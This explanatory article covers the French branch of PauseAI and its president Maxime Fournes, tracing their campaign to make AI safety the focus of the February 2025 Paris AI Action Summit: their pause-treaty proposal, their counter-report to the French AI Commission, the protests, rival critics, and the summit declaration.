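# Maxime Fournes and Pause IA at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

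## Who are Maxime Fournes and Pause IA, and what was the Paris summit?

Pause IA is a French association that campaigns for governments to halt development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until developers can make them safe. It is the French branch of PauseAI, an international movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings on AI. Pause IA campaigned for the summit to make AI safety its main topic, meaning the study and prevention of serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Maxime Fournes, then the association's president, led the campaign and spoke for it in the press.

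### Fournes and the association

Fournes is an engineer. He says he spent about ten years in deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies current AI, and he has also described working in quantitative finance. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, he grew worried after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3.5 in 2022, because risks that most people had thought were decades away now looked close. He took a sabbatical to decide what to do and joined PauseAI in November 2023. He says he then worked full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly building up the French branch.

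Fournes worries most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview with PauseAI, he described AI developers as racing to build "a God-like entity that will basically most likely kill everyone".

In December 2025, PauseAI announced that Fournes would become chief executive of the international organisation. Clémence Peyrot, a former campaign manager at the animal advocacy group PAZ, replaced him as president of Pause IA, a post that PauseAI's English-language pages call "director". Anything Fournes wrote in 2026 therefore comes from the head of the international organisation, with a year's hindsight on the summit.

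Pause IA is a separate legal entity with its own organisation. PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*, which advertised for Fournes's successor in 2025, described an established association with its own board, volunteer teams and strategy, which the new director was to refine. The director would work with the French board but report to PauseAI's global organising director. PauseAI has since made the arrangement more formal with a March 2026 charter, which defines it as a federation of national chapters and local groups that share a mission and a message but otherwise run their own affairs (PauseAI, 2026). At the time of the summit, the movement was a looser network of volunteers with little money. It says it has spent less than $600,000 in total since 2023, across more than fifteen countries. PauseAI US, despite its name, is a separate organisation with different leaders.

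### What a pause would mean

The movement defines "pause" fairly precisely. In its October 2024 proposal, the version current when the summit opened, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to the training of general AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, unless their safety could be guaranteed. During training, a developer uses large amounts of data to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. The halt would cover any system that had more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or was expected by its developers to be more capable than GPT-4. An inspector could check the size and the amount of computation before a training run began, but expected capability would have to be forecast and would presumably be disputed.

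PauseAI wanted every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI's example was a billion parameters, a thousandth of the trillion-parameter line, so even fairly small models would need a permit. The agency would also have to approve the release of finished models, after testers had tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. To catch anyone who secretly trained a forbidden model, PauseAI suggested tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers.

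The proposal does not apply to specialised AI. PauseAI gives the example of image recognition that helps doctors diagnose cancer. The movement states in its charter that it is not against technology and does not want to stop AI development permanently.

The halt is better described as indefinite than temporary, because it has no end date. It would last until researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend. PauseAI concedes in its proposal that this problem may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. A technical solution would not be enough by itself, since PauseAI also demands strong democratic control over anything that developers go on to build.

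Pause IA's undated essay *La faisabilité d'une pause* ("The feasibility of a pause") argues that governments could enforce a pause by monitoring the chips that train large models, much as they monitor the materials for nuclear weapons. The supply chain for these chips depends on very few companies: the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan is the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs the best-performing processors.

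Pause IA cites older agreements as precedents. The Montreal Protocol banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1986. Other treaties prohibit biological and chemical weapons. Perhaps the most interesting case on Pause IA's list is the United Nations declaration on human cloning, which was not binding, yet some sixty countries went on to ban the practice wholly or in part. The comparisons are limited because none of these agreements restrained a general-purpose technology that large companies were racing to sell. Pause IA answers that the AI it fears is not yet built into society and that only a handful of laboratories are developing it, which should make it easier to regulate than, say, petrochemicals.

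The movement has shifted somewhat on whether one country could pause first. The French essay argued that a worldwide agreement was not yet strictly necessary. A pause in the United States, or even in California alone, might be enough, since China and everyone else seemed far behind. PauseAI's 2024 proposal also urged individual countries to act immediately, but added that none could be expected to give up its competitive position for long while others continued. By June 2026 the movement was firmly emphasizing the treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes agreed with their critics that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution.

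This is why a summit mattered so much to a small protest group. PauseAI argued in 2024 that countries usually reach international agreements at summits, and that a treaty should be the main goal of the AI summits then under way. Pause IA had drawn up its own treaty project, which its *Presentation Document* included in the programme of a conference planned for the weekend before the Paris summit. The calls for a treaty continued after the summit. In 2026, Fournes's *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* urged supporters to press the British government to convene a summit for a pause treaty. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that Pause IA had called a march for 14 November, from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to demand the same treaty.

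### Why the movement has a single demand

Fournes explained this persistence in a June 2026 post with Matilda da Rui, a colleague at PauseAI, though his reasoning may not have been exactly the same in February 2025. They called the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". Their goal is to prevent a catastrophe, and they would back a better means if one turned up. But they argued that a movement needs one demand its members can state and defend, because it cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policy options.

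Fournes added a second reason in the comments under the post, which appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong. He argued that a demand that stays "simple and legible" holds a movement together, and that a precise one also makes the movement hard for political actors with other aims to take over and use. He was partly answering a commenter who had passed on a worry from a private group chat that industry or politicians would probably co-opt a mass movement against AI, and that the result could be worse than having no movement. For instance, public alarm might lead to rules that entrenched the biggest AI companies or left China alone at the front of the field. The commenter did not find this a good enough reason to stop campaigning, and another participant objected that it would count equally against any attempt to regulate AI.

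Fournes's answer has some merit. If supporters know that they are asking for a binding treaty that halts certain training runs, they can tell when a politician offers them something else. But this clarity protects the message better than the result, since a government can still pass a weak law and call it a pause. Fournes also leaves the tailoring of proposals for policymakers largely to other organisations. A single large demand has another drawback when judging the Paris summit, because nearly every summit, including one that makes modest progress, will fall short when measured against a binding worldwide treaty.

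### From Bletchley Park to the Grand Palais

The series of summits that PauseAI hoped would produce a treaty began with the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024. Both centred on safety. The British capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In Seoul, a number of AI companies signed safety commitments covering frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

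France expanded the event to more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and replaced "Safety" with "Action" in its title. CSIS saw the new name as a sign that the hosts were moving from an exclusive focus on safety towards AI adoption. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), however, described the meeting as building on the advances made at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Much of the disagreement between Pause IA and the organisers was about whether the Paris summit continued the work of the earlier ones or changed the subject.

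France chaired the summit jointly with India, so President Emmanuel Macron shared the role with Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Some thirty countries and international institutions sat on the steering committee, and more than 800 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups had taken part in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024. The discussions had five themes:

- public service AI
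- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- the global governance of AI

None of these titles contains the word "safety", but one of the ministry's stated objectives was access to "independent, safe and reliable AI" for a wide range of users. The others were AI that does less harm to the environment and effective, inclusive global governance.

The summit closed a longer "AI Action Week". Scientists met at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February, followed by a weekend of public cultural events. On Monday 10 February, governments, companies, researchers, artists and campaigners attended a forum at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. On 11 February, the heads of state and government held their plenary session, which ended with a declaration, while companies and investors attended a business day at Station F, the Paris start-up campus. There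 were also around a hundred side events. According to CSIS, some dealt with the dangers of frontier AI, particularly loss of human control.

Outside groups sent their proposals to Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for the summit. One came from the Future of Life Institute (2024), which is much larger and richer than PauseAI and also campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Like Pause IA, it looked to the summit for safety measures. It wanted the summit to serve as a forum where all the major governments, including China, could discuss AI safety, and it asked for a firm political commitment to new worldwide safety standards, especially for increasingly powerful general-purpose systems.

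The announcement that drew most attention to France itself was €109 billion of investment in AI in the country. Speaking at the Grand Palais on the evening of 10 February, Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, said that the summit had confirmed this sum "for the years to come". He described it as private investment, from foreign and French investors, that would go into data centres, computing capacity and partnerships with large French companies. He gave no breakdown by investor and no timetable. He said that the sum matched, relative to the size of the French market, the big announcements that companies had recently made in the United States.

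Separately, during the same two days, a group of more than sixty European investors, AI providers and industrial companies pledged €150 billion for AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced another €50 billion. The total was €200 billion.

Macron's pitch to investors relied largely on electricity. He told them that France got more than three quarters of its power from nuclear plants and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so it could supply new data centres without depriving households or industry. The government had already identified 35 sites. He promised to build on them the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline, simplified procedures and one person in charge. He said the heads of state and government would address regulation and the protection of the public interest the next day.

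## What did Pause IA object to before the summit?

Pause IA first objected to the expert advice behind French AI policy. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission was a government advisory body that worked from September 2023 to February 2024. Anne Bouverot, who later organised the summit, co-chaired it with the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission published its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"), on 13 March 2024.

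The Commission mainly argued that France had fallen behind but could still catch up. Investment in AI was twenty times higher in the United States than in France, and three or four times higher after adjusting for wealth. Twelve companies had built the thirty most accurate foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products depend, and only three were European. The Commission estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to France's annual output by 2034. It dealt with public fears in a chapter called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it".

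### The counter-report

Fournes directed Pause IA's reply, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). Volunteers spent about 400 hours on it and wanted it to shape the French debate before the summit. It probably appeared in the last five months before the event. An English draft of its summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, still had blanks for the numbers of supporting experts and organisations. An identifier in the draft's web address suggests it was uploaded on 2 September 2024.

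Pause IA made seven criticisms of the Commission. In its view, the Commission had:

- ignored the warnings of most AI experts without giving a reason
- failed to anticipate how AI would develop in the short term
- left out the whole scientific field of AI safety
- distorted facts and data to support an overly optimistic picture
- played down the risks it did identify, especially to jobs and cybersecurity
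- failed to apply the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a possible catastrophe before they have full proof of it
- worked less rigorously than the bodies behind similar reports in other countries

Pause IA's four recommendations were much milder than its criticisms might suggest, and did not include a pause. The group wanted the government to change the Commission's membership, urgently consult AI safety experts, publish an addendum on the neglected risks and open an informed public debate. The last of these is similar to the Commission's own first recommendation, which was to help the public decide collectively how AI should enter society.

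### The warning about extinction

In one of its complaints, Pause IA correctly pointed out that a footnote in the Commission's report cites the wrong document. The Commission wrote that in the spring of 2023 sixty AI experts and famous people had signed a declaration urging the world to take the risk of human extinction from uncontrolled AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. This describes a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which hundreds of experts signed. But the footnote names *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023.

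The error is small, but it matters here because anyone who followed the footnote would have mistaken a broad warning for a specific demand. The letter called on developers to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. The statement proposed no particular policy, so a person could sign it and still oppose a pause.

Pause IA also said that the AI Commission mocked such warnings "without any scientific justification". The Commission gave extinction little space, and its treatment was partly mocking. "The extinction of mankind is no mean feat!" it remarked, before recalling the old fear that the speed of trains would blind their passengers. However, it added that railways had caused serious accidents, which public authorities had to deal with. It also gave a reason for its view, saying that no AI system could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten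 humanity. It said that the more distant prospects called for "vigilance", and that France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks.

This answer is weak because it concerns AI as it stood in early 2024. The Commission wrote that "today's AI" would not end humanity, which few people worried about extinction would have disputed. Pause IA argued that the Commission implicitly assumed technical progress would suddenly stop, and that this made all its other underestimates worse. The criticism seems fair, particularly since the Commission looked ahead when it discussed benefits. It projected ten years of productivity gains by comparing AI with electricity in 1920s Europe and with digital technology in the United States around 2000. It even considered that AI might generate new scientific ideas and raise growth permanently.

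The same chapter includes a 2023 Ipsos survey in which 68 per cent of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development, as did 74 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Chinese. The Commission treated this as the kind of fear that every major technology arouses. Support for a pause was not a fringe opinion, though respondents may not have had anything as specific as PauseAI's treaty in mind.

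### Jobs

The draft summary said that the Commission "openly manipulates data" about employment. The finished text used milder wording. As its first example, Pause IA said that the Commission had called an approach inconclusive and then, two sentences later, claimed that it showed a positive effect on employment.

This appears to refer to the AI Commission's discussion of an American study of customer service staff who had received an AI assistant. The Commission acknowledged that the study did not find an effect on total employment. It reported that employees with the assistant were less likely to leave, by 8.6 percentage points a month, with a larger difference among recent recruits, and concluded that the study "suggests a positive effect of generative AI on employment". But a company can keep more of its staff and still hire fewer people, so a fall in resignations does not show that AI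 creates jobs.

The Commission's own analysis of French companies was better. It compared 321 firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but employment then grew faster in the firms that adopted AI. The Commission warned that this result might not hold for the whole country, because a firm that adopts AI may take customers, and therefore jobs, from its competitors. It relied on American research for the wider effect, which linked AI adoption to higher employment across whole sectors.

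The Commission also published results that went against its general message. Firms that used AI for marketing or administrative management reduced their mid-level administrative and commercial staff. This openness is hard to reconcile with a charge of manipulation. A more serious limitation is that the French data stop in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the generative AI that had prompted the report. The Commission recognised that generative AI could reduce the number of jobs for doctors, teachers, lawyers, journalists and artists.

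Pause IA's second example was a study that put the risk of AI replacing work at 30 per cent. According to the draft, the Commission cited this figure and then disregarded it. The Commission's headline estimate was that AI could directly replace only 5 per cent of jobs, because 19 out of 20 jobs include tasks that AI cannot perform. But an employer can cut staff without automating a whole job. If AI does half the work of an office, the remaining work may need fewer people, even if every job there includes something that AI cannot do. The 5 per cent figure therefore leaves out a good deal of possible job loss, and it will go out of date as AI becomes able to do more.

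### Cybersecurity

Pause IA complained that the AI Commission had dismissed the risks to cybersecurity in two sentences. The Commission's overview of malicious uses does give cybercrime only two sentences. In the first, the Commission says that criminals are already using generative AI to make convincing forgeries, much as robbers a century ago began escaping by car. In the second, it sees no sign that AI will give criminals a lasting advantage, provided that defenders can use the technology too. It cites no evidence for this, although in the next sentence, on chemical and biological weapons, it cites a study from the American research organisation RAND. A chart on the same page lists cybercrime and cyberterrorism as risks.

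Pause IA replied that AI already outperformed 88 per cent of human hackers in certain competitions. This was fairly weak evidence about attacks on real companies, because competition organisers set well-defined problems that they know can be solved.

Still, Pause IA was right that the subject needed more than two sentences. The Commission's reassurance depended on defenders being able to use AI too, and the Commission gave no reason there to expect that they would.

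### The Commission's members and the counter-report's supporters

Pause IA blamed most of these failings on the membership of the AI Commission. By its count, nine members came from industry, four from academia and two from civil society, and none was an expert in AI safety. It argued that industry representatives who favoured fast, lightly regulated development had a conflict of interest in assessing the dangers.

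These numbers show an imbalance, but not that any member bent a conclusion to suit an employer. The Commission also had to advise on investment, computing power and skills, which people in industry know well. It says it consulted 7,000 people and heard from 600 experts and stakeholders, but being consulted did not give them a say in the conclusions. Pause IA's complaint is stronger on the lack of a safety expert, who would probably have noticed that the footnote cited the wrong document.

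Bouverot was a reasonable choice for special envoy to the summit, having just spent six months co-chairing the country's main inquiry into AI. But the appointment meant that someone whose report had treated extinction as hypothetical was now preparing a meeting that Pause IA wanted to devote largely to that danger.

Fourteen outside experts backed Pause IA's counter-report to different degrees. Four validated the whole text, eight gave their support (one of them for a single part only), and two validated one subsection. Pause IA did not ask any of them to validate the recommendations, and one expert said that his support did not imply support for a pause.

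The endorsements support Pause IA's claim that the Commission had neglected serious concerns about AI. They do not show that the experts wanted to replace members of the Commission, let alone seek an international treaty to halt the training of powerful models. Someone could agree with every criticism in the counter-report and conclude only that France should spend more on safety research.

Fourteen people also cannot show what most AI experts think. The draft *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report* first accused the Commission of disregarding "a significant portion of AI experts", including a majority of specialists in AI safety, but its list of criticisms said a majority of all AI experts. The first version is easy to defend. Agreement among safety specialists carries some weight, although many of them presumably entered the field because they were worried about AI. A claim about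 the majority of all AI experts would need survey evidence, and the draft offers none.

### The summit's agenda

The draft ended by describing the summit as an opportunity for France to lead on AI safety. By early 2025, the international movement, PauseAI, thought France was wasting that opportunity. *Next International Protest*, its call for demonstrations around the summit, listed the five official themes and objected that the organisers had "given very little time to AI Safety". It called this a mistake when AI capabilities were advancing so quickly, and asked governments to make safety the focus of the meeting.

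PauseAI made three demands of governments. The first was to work together on treaties and regulations to reduce serious and existential risks and rein in the companies racing to build more powerful systems. The second was to plan international bodies to enforce those rules, and the third was to share and review the best ways for each country to contribute. These demands were looser than PauseAI's 2024 treaty proposal, which included numerical limits on training. A government could have accepted all three without agreeing to a pause, which PauseAI mentioned only when it described its own purpose.

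Before the summit, Pause IA published a counter-report accusing the French government's advisers of putting optimism about AI ahead of its dangers. A brief search of press coverage found no statement by Fournes himself directly addressing the turn from safety to innovation and investment, although he may well have made one.

The organisers answered that they had kept safety on the agenda, within the theme of "trust in AI". Safety now shared the programme with work, culture, public interest and governance. The French Foreign Ministry's presentation of the summit described "unprecedented opportunities" in health, education and labour, while acknowledging that the rapid spread of AI also created major challenges. According to CSIS, Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than safety and risk management. CSIS also noted that the summit addressed environmental sustainability and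 making AI accessible in poorer countries. A meeting devoted to the most dangerous future models could easily have left out these subjects.

Bouverot's AI Commission had already set out much of the reasoning for a broader approach. It wrote that existential dangers "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". It also considered the concentration of advanced AI in a few countries and companies a systemic risk in itself, and called for industrial and competition policy to address it. By this reasoning, attracting investment to France was partly a way to reduce that risk. Pause IA thought more investment in the most powerful models would increase the danger by bringing another competitor into the race.

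The Commission also feared what would happen to a country that held back. It gave the example of China, whose rulers turned against foreign trade in the second half of the seventeenth century, partly, according to the Commission, because they feared new technologies. Until then, Chinese output per person had been only 10 to 20 per cent below that of Britain or France. Two centuries later it was five times lower, and by 1900 it was ten times lower.

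This is a reasonable warning against withdrawing from a technology while rivals continue, and it counts against Pause IA's earlier suggestion that the United States might pause alone. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty that binds every major power. PauseAI also did not want to keep AI in general out of the economy, since its proposal did not restrict specialised systems.

Placing safety under "trust in AI" also did not guarantee that delegates would discuss the most pressing safety questions. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, setting out how they will manage dangerous capabilities, in time for the Paris summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence and security research institute RUSI, pointed out that the summit's programme included no follow-up from those companies. This gap was more specific than the one PauseAI had identified,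 and the organisers could have filled it without giving up any of their five themes.

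## What did Pause IA do in Paris, and who took notice?

Pause IA planned a conference and a street protest in Paris around the summit. It is unclear how either went. A short search found no report or attendance figure, but it did not cover the group's own website or PauseAI's list of media coverage, the most likely places to find one. The evidence is somewhat better for the protests that PauseAI called in other cities on the same days.

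### The conference

Pause IA wanted to hold a full day of talks on 8 or 9 February, the weekend before the summit. In a document for potential partners, it gave the event the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI" and expected more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations. It planned round tables, exhibition stands, a competition for young researchers and a presentation of the group's treaty project. Fournes and a colleague, Gilles Bréda, were the contacts.

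At that point, Pause IA had not confirmed an auditorium or named any speakers, and it was inviting partners to help design the programme. The figure of 200 was therefore a target, and an ambitious one for a movement whose London protest that weekend drew about twenty people, though a day of talks might attract people who would never join a demonstration.

The plan shows Pause IA trying out a different role from that of a protest group. It wanted politicians, officials, researchers and specialised journalists to attend, and promised them "constructive dialogue" and "realistic solutions". The word "pause" appears in the document only in the group's name. This approach is quite different from the single blunt demand that Fournes defended in 2026.

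If the conference did go ahead, volunteers in Paris would have had to run it in the middle of a week of protests.

### The protests

PauseAI called protests in 18 places across 16 countries between 7 and 11 February, and listed Paris first. Three of the places were in Norway, three were in central Africa (Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména), and only one, New York, was in the United States. The organisers in Zürich and Milan had not yet settled the details. PauseAI had called international protests before, in October 2023, May 2024 and November 2024, and had also planned a demonstration at Bletchley Park during the first summit.

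The call gave no date, time or meeting point for Paris. The turnout, the slogans and the names of any speakers there remain unknown. PauseAI's index of posts, as it stood in 2026, listed the call but no separate article about what happened, though it also linked to a general list of past protests.

London is the only city with a published attendance count. Jones reported in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, an article in the local newspaper *Westminster Extra*, that around 20 members gathered in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February. In Brazzaville, 16 people signed up on the page for Mianguila's *Manifestation Sur L'intelligence Artificielle À Brazzaville*, but registrations are a poor guide to attendance.

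Other groups also seem to have prepared for small gatherings. According to *2 PauseAI Copenhagen Protest* (2025), the host in Copenhagen offered to bring a printed sign for everyone who replied and hoped to have hot drinks delivered. PauseAI's Danish branch would pay for dinner afterwards. *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* describes campaigners' plans for an information session by a fountain, a group photograph and a vigil at twilight.

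In *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)*, PauseAI NYC said it hoped to persuade the delegates to be "the adults in the room" and vote to enforce AI safety internationally. This overestimated the summit, which was to end with a declaration rather than a vote on enforceable rules. PauseAI's central call was more realistic, asking only for work towards future treaties.

New York also emphasized extinction less than Fournes usually did. Its list of present dangers included deepfakes, discrimination against minorities, technology addiction, autonomous weapons and environmental damage. The French groups that opposed the summit for quite different reasons shared several of these concerns.

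PauseAI also had a petition on Change.org, which asked the French organisers and the national delegations to make safety the focus of the Paris summit and of future ones. On 4 February, Vinje (2025) thanked the signatories in *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus* and invited them to join the movement, write to politicians and go to their nearest protest. The update gave no number of signatures, and the total remains unknown, so the petition is little use as a measure of public support, though PauseAI could also use it to find new volunteers. A year later, PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email policymakers before the next summit, in India.

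### Press coverage

The search found no press report of Pause IA's conference or protest in Paris. PauseAI has credited the French branch's protests up to late 2025 with about thirty articles in the French media in total, but this figure does not show how many, if any, were about the summit.

Jones at least shows how one local newspaper presented the movement. The article opened by calling the protesters "campaigners against AI", which is broader than their position, but then correctly said that they wanted a temporary stop to the development of advanced systems. It quoted Joseph Miller, who co-hosted the protest and later became director of PauseAI UK, complaining that governments were "racing ahead with no consent from society". Someone could agree with this argument about democracy without believing that AI might kill everyone.

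Pause IA was not the only group protesting that week. An anti-industrial student group, the Assemblée Générale Anti-Industrielle Parisienne, had called a rally outside the Grand Palais for 2 p.m. on Sunday 9 February, so a French report of an anti-AI demonstration there that afternoon does not necessarily refer to Pause IA.

### Hiatus and other critics in Paris

The student group objected to much more than the most powerful models. AGAIP (2025) said in a press release that its members had blocked a university building on the Condorcet campus, on the edge of Paris, on the morning of 7 February. They wanted to stop classes that celebrated technological development and to debate the dangers of AI with students. The group called the summit a meeting of "techno-fanatics" and applied the label to the researchers, artists and NGOs attending.

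A counter-summit was due to open on 10 February at the Théâtre de la Concorde, near the Grand Palais. The philosopher Éric Sadin had designed it and organised it with a journalists' union, the Syndicat National des Journalistes. The Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices, a group of artists' and authors' unions, supported the event in *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025) and expected it to present concrete evidence of how AI was already affecting people's lives and work.

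The broadest of these initiatives was Hiatus, a coalition of French civil society organisations formed to resist the mass deployment of AI. It launched on 7 February, according to *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (jmfouquer, 2025), a post on the website of the political movement Ensemble. In *AI Action Summit: Accelerating, whatever the cost*, the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net explained that it had started the coalition.

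Hiatus complained mainly about harm that it believed AI was already doing. Its founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, lists the extraction of raw materials, the use of water and energy, the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, discrimination, and the loss of skills in trades from farming to the arts. Hiatus also argued in it that AI in public services went together with austerity. The manifesto does not mention human extinction or an AI system escaping control.

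The two groups also disagreed, at least implicitly, about what AI is. Pause IA takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could become more capable than people, while Hiatus treated promises of revolutionary AI as more of the sales talk that had accompanied computers for half a century. From that point of view, warnings about superhuman machines may also look like advertising, although Hiatus does not make this accusation in the manifesto.

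Hiatus had allies who were much more established in French politics than Pause IA's. The 22 people named as first signatories included leaders or representatives of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (a human rights association), the trade union federation Solidaires, the secondary teachers' union SNES-FSU, and unions of magistrates and lawyers. Attac, which campaigns against free-market globalisation, and several environmental groups also signed. Pause IA's known supporters were its sister groups abroad and the fourteen experts who had endorsed at least part of its counter-report. Teachers' unions and human rights associations can mobilise their members on many issues, while Pause IA had to find people who already cared about its single issue.

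The manifesto ended with a demand for democratic control of AI and a "drastic limitation" of its uses. PauseAI also wants democratic control, but its proposed treaty against training more powerful models would let public offices and employers keep using the AI they already had, which was much of what Hiatus opposed. Strict limits on the use of AI in France would not stop a laboratory in California from training the kind of model that Pause IA feared. Governments could adopt both policies, but either one alone would leave most of the other group's problem unsolved.

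Hiatus and Pause IA had some common ground, since both opposed the international AI race. Hiatus called European policy absurd because Europe could probably never catch up with the United States and China, and dangerous because AI was concentrating power and speeding up ecological damage. Pause IA thought the race was dangerous whoever won it.

The search found no sign that Pause IA and the coalition cooperated. It found no joint event or statement, and Pause IA is not among the organisations represented by the 22 first signatories. The two may still have had informal contact, or Pause IA may have later signed the fuller list that the coalition kept online.

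### The march of November 2026

Pause IA later called another large protest in Paris, for Saturday 14 November 2026, this time aimed at Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The two presidents were due to meet in China a few days later at a summit of Asia-Pacific governments. According to the call in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, the organisers wanted them to make a deal to stop the AI arms race. Pause IA was organising the march with Stop The AI Race, and others planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington on the same day.

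The route was part of the message. The marchers were to meet near the American embassy at eleven o'clock, walk along the Seine and stop near the Chinese embassy at noon. They would finish opposite the Eiffel Tower, on a terrace at the Trocadéro that is named after human rights because the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights there. The event would take two hours.

The demand was easier to understand than PauseAI's February 2025 list because the marchers asked two people for one agreement. But it would be harder to meet, since the French government could have added a safety session on its own, while no one in Paris could deliver a deal between Washington and Beijing.

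Boero announced the march on the French technology news site Clubic on 6 November, calling it a march for AI safety and pointing out the symbolism of the route. That article alone was more press coverage than the search found for the 2025 Paris protest. But the search found no report from the day of the march and no turnout figure, so the two Paris protests cannot be compared by size.

Journalists also had other marches to cover that Saturday, as several organisations with different causes had called demonstrations in Paris and elsewhere in France. L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026) put the expected deployment at 70,000 police officers and gendarmes.

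Figures from abroad suggest that the wider movement had grown since the Paris summit. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) counted about 90 people at a rally by the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November 2026. In London, where about 20 had turned out in February 2025, more than 300 marched past the offices of AI companies on 28 February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Both 2026 figures come from the organisers, and PauseAI held the London march jointly with other groups, so the turnout does not show how much its own following in the city had grown.

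By five days after the date of the Paris march, Trump had rejected global regulation of AI while Xi had called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The marchers wanted an agreement that required both presidents.

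## How did Pause IA judge the declaration and the outcome, and was it right?

A brief search found no statement by Fournes or Pause IA about the leaked draft of the declaration, the final text or the summit as a whole. One may well exist, since the group had spent months trying to change the summit's focus. The closest available evidence is what Fournes said to the press on the first day and what the international movement, PauseAI, predicted beforehand.

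### What Fournes and the wider movement said

On Monday 10 February, the day before the leaders adopted the declaration, Fournes spoke at a small protest in the Place de la Bastille. According to Africanews' *Paris AI summit experts address threats and safety* (2025), he said that the group was not asking anyone to stop using AI and that its target was "the people who are creating these weapons of mass destruction". He called for an international treaty to halt the development of AI systems and suggested that the United States and China should sign it. PauseAI's 2024 proposal had called for every member of the United Nations to join, but Fournes's version needed only those two governments. The United States had sent Vice-President JD Vance to Paris, and China had sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing.

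The article is confusing about who organized the protest. It calls Fournes "head of the collective" without naming the collective, then attributes the demonstration to Beyond Fossil Fuels, which was urging technology companies to give up coal, oil and gas. The two groups may have protested in the same square, or the writer may have merged two events.

PauseAI had already written on its web page about AI summits, apparently in the autumn of 2024, that Paris seemed "increasingly unlikely" to lead to the international regulation it wanted. It complained that France had dropped the word "Safety" from the summit's name and made safety one of five tracks. It also objected to Anne Bouverot, whom it called an AI sceptic. In its call for protests, PauseAI warned that the summit would be "a lost opportunity" unless it focused on safety.

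The London protest adds little evidence on this question. Jones wrote that the leaked draft showed very little progress on safety regulation, but this was the newspaper's wording, not a quotation from the campaigners.

This section therefore assesses the international movement's judgement that the summit would neglect safety and produce no serious regulation. Nothing suggests that Pause IA disagreed.

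### The text of the declaration

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, obtained a draft dated 30 January and published the whole text in *Leaked* in the week before the summit. For the final version, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) put online, the drafters only filled in the number of countries, spelled out an abbreviation and made a few other cosmetic edits. On 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) was already circulating as the text "to be adopted". PauseAI's protests began that day, too late to have much chance of influencing the wording.

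The signatories set six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- making AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and growth
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The declaration has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories stated that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the declaration.

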